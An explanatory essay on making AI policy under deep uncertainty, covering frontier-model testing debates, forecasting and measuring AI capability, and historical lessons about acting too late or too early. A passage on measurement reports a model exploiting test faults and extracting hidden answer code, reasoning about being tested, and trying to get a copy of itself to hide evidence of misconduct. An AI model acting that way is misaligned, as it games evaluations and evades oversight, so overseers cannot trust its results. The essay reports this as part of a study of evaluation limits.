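# Making AI Policy Under Deep Uncertainty: How Governments Can Act Before the Evidence Is Clear

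## What is deep uncertainty, and why does it arise with AI?

AI policy covers government decisions about which AI systems companies may build and sell, and how quickly hospitals, schools, firms and government offices adopt them. Governments make many of these decisions under deep uncertainty, meaning that the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, what a measure would lead to, how likely the possible results are, or how much each result matters. Policy analysts developed the idea for other long-range problems, such as climate change and economic development.

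One question is whether a government should require tests on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before its developer releases it. Britain has had a public body that can run such tests, the AI Security Institute, since November 2023. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). It tested them by voluntary agreement with the developers, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks is too weak. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator and that developers' goodwill does not guarantee it access to new models before release.

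In the first week of December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before they go on sale, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a British law could do little to restrain frontier work because American and Chinese companies do most of it, and that such a law might leave Britain without the technology it needs to deal with the dangers. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same fear of losing access to the newest models.

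The United States also relies on companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for tests of frontier models' hacking ability, and the White House invited companies to take part voluntarily when it finished the framework that August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

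### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech, "risk" and "uncertainty" mean nearly the same thing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not.

A fair die is a simple example of risk, since anyone can calculate the one-in-six chance of each number without throwing it. Nobody can work out from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn, but an insurer with enough records of past fires can estimate the number. An earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* describes a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. The share that bursts is practically constant, so the maker treats the breakage as a fixed cost and passes it on to customers, and the size of the share hardly matters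 as long as the maker knows it.

Uncertainty in Knight's sense arises when there is no group of comparable cases, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Frontier models are close to this case. Developers build each one to do things its predecessors could not, so earlier models differ somewhat from new ones, and nobody has a large set of comparable releases from which to estimate how often disasters happen.

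Knight was concerned with missing probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, described a wider predicament. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- which conceptual model describes how the main forces at work affect one another
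- what probabilities to give to the important variables in that model
- how to value the outcomes

The first item is the least familiar. Lempert and colleagues illustrate it with World3, a computer model from the early 1970s. A team built it for the Club of Rome, whose members came from business, politics and science in different countries. In most of the model's runs, economic growth eventually outstripped natural resources and the world economy collapsed. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a resource grows scarce and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute. The two sides disagreed about which causes belonged in the model, so better figures on the world's resources would not have ended the dispute.

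The British dispute over testing is similar. Metreweli assumes that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, much as it does aircraft, while Reynolds expects a national law to drive the best models away. Both effects could occur together, and no country's experience yet shows which would be larger. The dispute also involves values. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts missing definitions of acceptable harm first on its list of ten gaps in Britain's safety framework, and insists that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Laboratory measurements of what a model does can't settle how many months of delay to a useful medical tool are worth accepting for a somewhat smaller chance of catastrophe.

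Knight himself conceded that when a person faces a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act, because they turn their opinion into something like odds and act on those. This seems right for someone deciding alone. But a minister has to justify the odds to colleagues, companies and legislators who hold different ones. If they also disagree about what the law would cause, assigning probabilities to its effects does not remove the disagreement.

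### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to act on AI share a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society exposed to serious damage in the meantime. The report is a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no particular policy.

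The dilemma arises because AI capabilities change faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. According to the same assessment, in the year to the end of 2025, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a person under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour. A careful study of how such agents affect employment can easily take more than a year, and by the time it appears, people have stopped using the systems it describes.

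The evidence is also uneven, and not everything about AI is deeply uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on harms from AI-generated media, and on software vulnerabilities, to be robust. Even these harms do not quite count as risk in Knight's sense. Investigators have documented many cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited, so an insurer would struggle to set a premium. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

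### Pace, rollout and effects

Arguments about how fast "AI" is moving often run together three separate unknowns.

One source of deep uncertainty is capability pace, the speed at which the best AI systems become able to do new or harder things. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. This is a wide range for lawmakers to plan for, and forecasters have only partly narrowed it.

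Another is rollout, the spread of AI into public services, firms and daily life. This can at least be partly measured by counting users. At the time of the report, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. So countries facing the same frontier can be at very different stages of rollout.

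AI's effects on jobs, safety, health and other areas are also uncertain. Some economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. Estimates of the gains vary too. The British committee quotes estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, a more than threefold difference.

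A government can be sure of one of these and ignorant of another. Suppose its testers establish that a new model finds 77% of the flaws in a body of real software, as one AI agent did in a competition that Bengio and colleagues describe. The government then has solid evidence of the model's capability but still does not know whether releasing it will make the country safer. Security teams can use the model to find and repair flaws, but criminals can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Much depends on rollout, including who gets access first and how fast hospitals and water companies install the repairs. The British committee notes that finding vulnerabilities protects key services only where someone can identify the affected systems and deploy a fix. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

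People draw bad inferences when they confuse the unknowns about AI's capability, rollout and effects. Someone who sees a startling new model and expects mass unemployment within the year is assuming that firms will adopt it quickly and cut jobs as a result. Others see steady employment figures and conclude that the models are weak, when most firms may have barely started to use them. Each unknown also calls for different policies. Tests before release address capability, rules for what public offices may buy address rollout, and support for people who lose their jobs addresses effects. That support may be worth having however quickly AI is rolled out.

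### Why timing matters

Uncertainty would be little more than a nuisance if governments could correct every mistake immediately and at no cost, because they could try a rule, watch its effects, and change it. In practice, three things prevent this.

Irreversibility means that a choice or a harm cannot be undone later, or only with great difficulty. The clearest example in AI is the open-weight model, whose internal parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can quickly withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues warn that published weights cannot be recalled, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. The British committee asks for stronger protections for this kind of release. Laws can also be hard to reverse, though to a lesser degree. An agency acquires staff and a budget, companies arrange their business around its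 rules, and some of them come to like the rules because they keep out competitors.

Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. A testing law has to be drafted and passed by parliament, and then it needs people who know how to test. Britain set up its AI institute in 2023, and three years later a committee was still listing the powers the institute lacked. If a measure takes two years to work and the danger will arrive in one, a government that waits to see the danger will have no protection when it comes.

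Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Travellers pay for it when they pay more for a refundable ticket. In AI policy, both opponents and supporters of a testing law can appeal to it. Opponents can argue that Parliament should not adopt a permanent scheme while the technology is changing, since it can always legislate next year. Supporters can answer that the release of a dangerous open-weight model would remove choices that no later Parliament could restore. Using option value to decide between them therefore requires identifying which choice is harder to undo, and economists have worked out the mathematics for comparing the two.

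Doing nothing is also a policy. While Parliament debates, developers keep releasing models and customers keep buying them. Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly get their AI through software subscriptions and cloud services. Each year without a rule therefore adds to the number of firms that would suffer if a later rule drove a supplier out. Waiting may still be right, but it leaves the decision about each release to the developer, and a government should defend that arrangement on its merits, as it would defend a law. A government that delays using AI in its own hospitals and offices should defend that choice too, since patients and taxpayers go without any benefits in the meantime.

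*Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (Walker, 2011), a farewell lecture at Delft University of Technology, opens with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that "we simply do not know," yet practical people have to act and decide.

### Predict then act, or monitor and adapt

The usual way to advise on such decisions is to predict first and act afterwards. Lempert and colleagues trace the formal version to decision theory of the 1960s. The analyst lists the options, works out the possible consequences of each, values each consequence, weights that value by the consequence's likelihood, and recommends the option with the best average. They concede that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. Lempert and Miro likewise say in the training video *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* that it works well when uncertainties are small.

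Some invented figures show where it goes wrong. Suppose a testing law would cost £100 million a year in delays and staff, and would prevent a disaster costing £10 billion. The law pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1%. One adviser puts the chance at 0.1%, so the law would save £10 million a year on average, a tenth of what it costs. Another puts it at 10%, so the law would save £1 billion a year, ten times what it costs. If the minister blends the two estimates, the law is worth passing once the second adviser gets more than one-eleventh of the weight, but neither adviser has a record of past disasters that could show whether that is too much. Now suppose Reynolds is right and the law would drive away the models that Britain needs for its defence. Then it may prevent no disaster at all, and changing the weights would not fix the calculation, because it assumes that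 the law works.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are a problem because a recommendation that is best for one set of inputs can be poor for another. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls such policies "brittle to surprise". Relying on predictions can also do political harm. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can often undermine trust in these conditions and get in the way of good decisions.

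The alternative appears in the subtitle of Walker's lecture, "From Predict And Act To Monitor And Adapt". A government that works this way looks for a first step that would turn out tolerably in many possible futures, without trying to settle which one will arrive. It then decides what to watch and changes course as it learns. Analysts have since built several planning methods on this idea. For frontier models, the first step might be to give the testing institute a legal right to see a model before release, but no power yet to forbid anything. The government could say in advance which test results would lead it to ask Parliament for that power. The country will have spent some money on testers if capabilities stall, but if they advance quickly, it will already have the access and staff and will need less time to introduce stronger measures.

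Reynolds would presumably object that even the first step could keep foreign developers away. He may be right, so that step is also a risk, though a smaller one. Adapting also does no good after an irreversible release, and it comes too late if a response takes longer to prepare than the warning allows. Most importantly, governments can't adapt unless they can see what is happening. The British committee found that developers have no duty to report incidents and that there is no statutory right to examine their models. Metreweli said Britain spends £80 million a year on its testing institute, while the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI.

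## How well can the pace of AI be forecast and its dangers measured?

A government that plans to monitor AI and adapt its policies must judge how capable models will be when its rules take effect and how dangerous existing models are. Forecasters and testers try to answer these questions, but both rely on measurements that new models keep making outdated.

### How forecasters work

Most long-range forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked its claims and citations.

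The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extend a trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the best-known one. It hires skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

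Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the horizon, the length of tasks AI can finish as measured by the time they take a person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At these rates, the horizon used to grow a little more than threefold a year and now grows about tenfold.

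The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure, because it combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Its scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

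Extending either trend assumes that its causes will persist, so the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It helps a government anticipate danger only if the score rises along with the abilities that make a model dangerous.

Surveys collect dates or probabilities from AI researchers, on the assumption that people who build these systems can see where the technology is heading. The latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues found dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Full automation depends on rollout as well as capability, but 69 years is a large gap between two such similar events.

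Forecasting platforms and panels pool many people's estimates in the hope that individual errors cancel out. On the platform Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on precise, short-term questions, but nobody knows whether it can predict an unprecedented event as well. Its definition of AGI is also easier to meet than the survey's, which probably explains part of the difference between their dates.

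Other forecasters model the research process. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when computers would have enough power to match the human brain, and arrived at a median of around 2050 for AGI. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so modest changes in the assumptions can move the date by decades. Tom Davidson later added a feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks it into stages: better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models.

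Whether this loop accelerates progress depends on how large each turn's gain is compared with the one before. If the first improvement is worth 10 points and each turn yields 80% of the previous gain, the total levels off at 50 points. If each turn yields 120%, the gains keep growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, provided some evidence on the loop. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Davidson took this as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought.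 He changed his view that progress would then run away only moderately, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop.

### Where forecasts have missed

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of passing 40 hours. In February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, more than twice its predecessor's time horizon. By March, Cotra had raised her estimate to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). If the working week in November's results means about 40 hours, this new estimate may prove too high, although her January forecast was too low. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the earlier and later results.

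Forecasters also underestimated how quickly models would improve at tasks done without writing out their reasoning. This ability matters for safety because overseers check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. One team, using data up to April 2026, expected the time horizon for tasks done without written reasoning to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

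Some forecasts of AI progress proved too fast in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might manage eight-hour tasks by that August. GPT-5, released that month, managed tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research, was also too fast. As a commenter pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the scenario included a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by the end of August 2025. The best model had 75%. Kokotajlo later moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. By November 2026, however, Mowshowitz interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of the original scenario.

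Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far either. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would fall below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a large share of companies' computing power. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November, based on a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Mathematics gives a cleaner test of forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The question was settled about a year later, in November 2026, when AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the Millennium problem about the distribution of prime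 numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of half of another Millennium problem, on the quantum theory of Yang and Mills. Five outside experts accepted that proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

The date of the proof should have surprised both groups, though one event can't show which gave the more accurate odds for 2040. If the chance were the same in each of 15 years, 81% by 2040 would mean about 10% in the first year, and 30% would mean about 2%. Anyone who expected AI to improve would have given the first year a lower chance still. The proof still favours the more confident group, which on this reckoning thought it four or five times as likely.

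Progress on some tasks does not imply equal progress on others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and many proofs. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

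Experts disagree widely about how AI will develop and how soon it might transform the economy. Some expect larger versions of present systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s, and a few heads of frontier laboratories say it could take one to four years. Others, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that language models lack an understanding of how the world works and that AGI needs a different design. Some economists and computer scientists accept fast technical progress but expect rollout to delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Debate may not resolve such disagreements. In one forecasting tournament, AI specialists and forecasters with strong records still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months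 of structured discussion.

### What a 30-month law would face

This disagreement matters in practice because laws take time to pass and enforce. Suppose a testing law takes 30 months from proposal to enforcement. If the best index score keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best models will score 35 points higher (2.5 years × 14 points) when enforcement begins than when the law was proposed. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

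A slowdown could mean a return to the pace before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024. A doubling would mean 28 points a year.

| Capability pace | Gain in 30 months | Lead time that would limit the gain to 35 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slowdown, 8 points a year | 20 points | about 52 months |
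| Recent pace, 14 points a year | 35 points | 30 months |
| Doubling, 28 points a year | 70 points | 15 months |

Even if progress slowed markedly, therefore, the law would apply to models as far beyond those available when work on it began as GPT-5 was beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In all three cases, drafters who name particular models or rely on a fixed set of tests would be writing for a past generation of models. If the pace of progress doubled, Parliament would have to halve the lead time to keep up as well as it does now.

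METR's findings at Anthropic give some evidence that the pace could double. Its range of 1.3 to 3 times would mean a gain of about 46 to 105 points in 30 months. But those findings concern one company, while Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year describes the best models from all companies. If the pace across all companies doubled only halfway through the 30 months, the gain would be about 53 points.

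The same arithmetic looks more dramatic when applied to time horizons. In 30 months, a horizon grows about 20-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 320-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. A horizon of one 40-hour week would grow to nearly five months of work in the first case and more than six years in the second. Cotra doubts that such long horizons would mean much, because people can usually split a year-long project into shorter tasks. A gain of 35 index points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger either. It might include the ability to break into a power grid, or it might consist mainly of better mathematics.

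### Why existing models are hard to measure

Testers are running out of sufficiently hard tasks. When METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates of growth also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied growth from about tenfold to seventeenfold a year, although the models had not changed.

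Models can also cheat on these tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting faults in the test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied largely on other benchmarks and the long-term trend for the conclusion that mattered for safety, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

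A valid score may still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and disputed standards of success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

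*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from index scores with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one writer's calculation, and the two sides of the comparison involve different kinds of tasks. But METR's own work supports the direction of the result, since agents did substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

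If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that they grow more slowly, in which case the delay will lengthen. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose tasks it does well. Cotra notes that agents have already completed some precisely specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months.

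Tests of how a model behaves are also less reliable because the model may recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such misbehaviour was still easy to see. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might be better behaved or might only be better at avoiding detection. METR thinks no ordinary test before release could show which was true without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

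Developers decide who gets that access and what outsiders may publish. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on the missing material. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. It says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

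Without the data, outsiders have to rely on what staff report, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may well still misjudge how much the tools help them.

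For the worst dangers, there are hardly any cases to count. Suppose 30 comparable models have been released without causing a catastrophe. If each had a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − *p*)^30, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The record therefore can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a risk of nearly one in ten per release. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean releases. The calculation also assumes that the models are alike, a condition that Knight thought was missing in cases of true uncertainty.

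### What research could settle in time

Much of this uncertainty could shrink within the 30 months of the example if developers cooperate or the law requires them to. The gap between tests and real use is a promising case because companies already hold the relevant records, as they do for AI's contribution to AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers could share internal productivity figures and logs with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

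Better tests would help too, but models outgrow them. If testers built tasks eight times as long as the best model can handle, and that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would catch up in under 11 months. Tests therefore need continuous funding. Governments may also learn whether larger models keep gaining new abilities. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence on this to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals of where AI is heading, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones.

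Within a policy cycle, more research is unlikely to establish when AGI will arrive, because forecasters' records cannot be checked against any past arrival of AGI. Studies of present systems also cannot settle how fast progress would become once AI had fully automated AI research. Sarma and colleagues think the speed of AGI's rollout may also stay unknown until real organisations and regulators have to deal with far more capable systems.

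The frequency of catastrophes would take longest to learn from experience. In the earlier example, two advisers put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and 10%. Three years without a disaster would barely help a minister choose between them, because even the 10% estimate implies a 73% chance of that happening. It would take about 22 years without a disaster to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower estimate, even if AI models stayed the same throughout.

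## What does it cost to act too late or too early?

Better forecasts may not arrive in time, so governments still face the evidence dilemma. There is no long record of governments acting too late or too early on frontier models, but they have done both with other technologies, medicines and epidemics.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about these effects,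 but change is hard because so much else depends on cars, which Collingridge called entrenchment. A hospital that has rebuilt its records and staffing around one AI supplier would be in a similar position.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions correctable; he did not think better prediction would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and can soon undo the small damage it does. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), this means keeping several options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. Collingridge distrusted projects that take a long time to build and need specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle.

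Correctability costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's theory gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Suppose a flexible system costs £100 million more than a rigid one, and would save £400 million if the choice proved to be a mistake. The flexibility is worth buying if the chance of a mistake is above 25%. But Collingridge held that nobody can estimate such chances early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could even have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution.

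Croy argues that knowledge comes by degrees. Someone in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. He therefore advises using whatever predictions are available and ensuring that at least some of the options under development can be corrected. This seems a better guide for AI than Collingridge's original version, because governments already know a good deal about some of AI's harms, such as fraud. But AI is still a hard case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists "weakly defined technological capabilities" among the features that have made risks harder to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description well.

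### Acting late

The best-known collection of late responses is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards. Doctors reported injuries from radiation as early as 1896. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last forms of it until 1999. Governments moved faster on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, agreeing to limit them in 1987 after a credible warning in 1974.

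Governments acted decades too late on asbestos, but in an epidemic even a week's delay can do great damage. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day in March 2020, before restrictions began to slow them. At that rate, cases double every 3.6 days and grow 3.8-fold in a week (1.21⁷).

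The table starts from an invented figure of 1,000 cases a day and compares this growth with a harm that rises by a fixed amount each week.

| Delay | Daily cases, doubling every 3.6 days | Increase during the latest week | Daily cases, rising by 2,800 a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 week | 3,800 | 2,800 | 3,800 |
| 2 weeks | 14,400 | 10,600 | 6,600 |
| 3 weeks | 54,800 | 40,400 | 9,400 |

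After one week, the two harms are the same size. The third week of delay adds as much harm as the first if growth is steady, but about 14 times as much if the harm keeps doubling. When harm is doubling, a government that expects the next week of delay to add only as much as the last will underestimate it every time.

By the same calculation, if cases grow 3.8-fold a week, acting a week earlier should leave about 26% as many, a reduction of 74%. Arnold and colleagues got the same figure from their simulations, and 93% for acting two weeks earlier. They also estimated that lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, since fewer cases take less time to bring down. If so, earlier action would have saved lives and also restricted people's freedom for less time.

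The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". It says that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020, and suggests that earlier restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown unnecessary. The figure comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave with the actual lockdown date, 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier, and 132,800 with one a week later. By these estimates, a further week's delay would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, over three times as many as locking down a week earlier would have prevented.

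These estimates are less certain than the Inquiry first made them sound. Knock and colleagues give a range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier lockdown, and they warn that it could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the Inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the figure. It had also learned that, in the model, both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown came a week earlier, while the Inquiry had mentioned only the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late.

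Some statisticians reject the model's estimates and argue that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If they are right, people's voluntary changes had already done much to slow the spread, and fewer people died because of the delay than the model estimates. Even then, voluntary changes a week earlier would have stopped the growth at a much lower level. The case for acting quickly depends more on the fact that infections were doubling, which was visible in the case counts at the time, than on which measure ended the growth.

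Part of the delay came from waiting for experts to agree. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a modeller from Imperial College London recalled that on 11 February 2020 his group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, and did not report a figure until after 1 March. Checking an alarming number is sensible, but an epidemic that doubles every 3.7 to 4.2 days, the modeller's estimate for mid-March, would grow more than 20-fold in the 19 days between those dates.

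### Acting early

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, some 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The programme cost federal, state and local governments about $124 million, and lawsuits probably cost the federal government about another $100 million.

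The decision looks better given what officials knew then than it does in hindsight. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, $124 million was worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Officials also remembered the 1957 pandemic, which killed about 70,000 Americans. People had received only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before massive outbreaks began that year.

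Ford did have an option that was easier to reverse. One member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. That would still have cost money, but stored vaccine would not have caused side effects. Officials objected that distribution would take too long, a problem that a faster delivery system would have solved.

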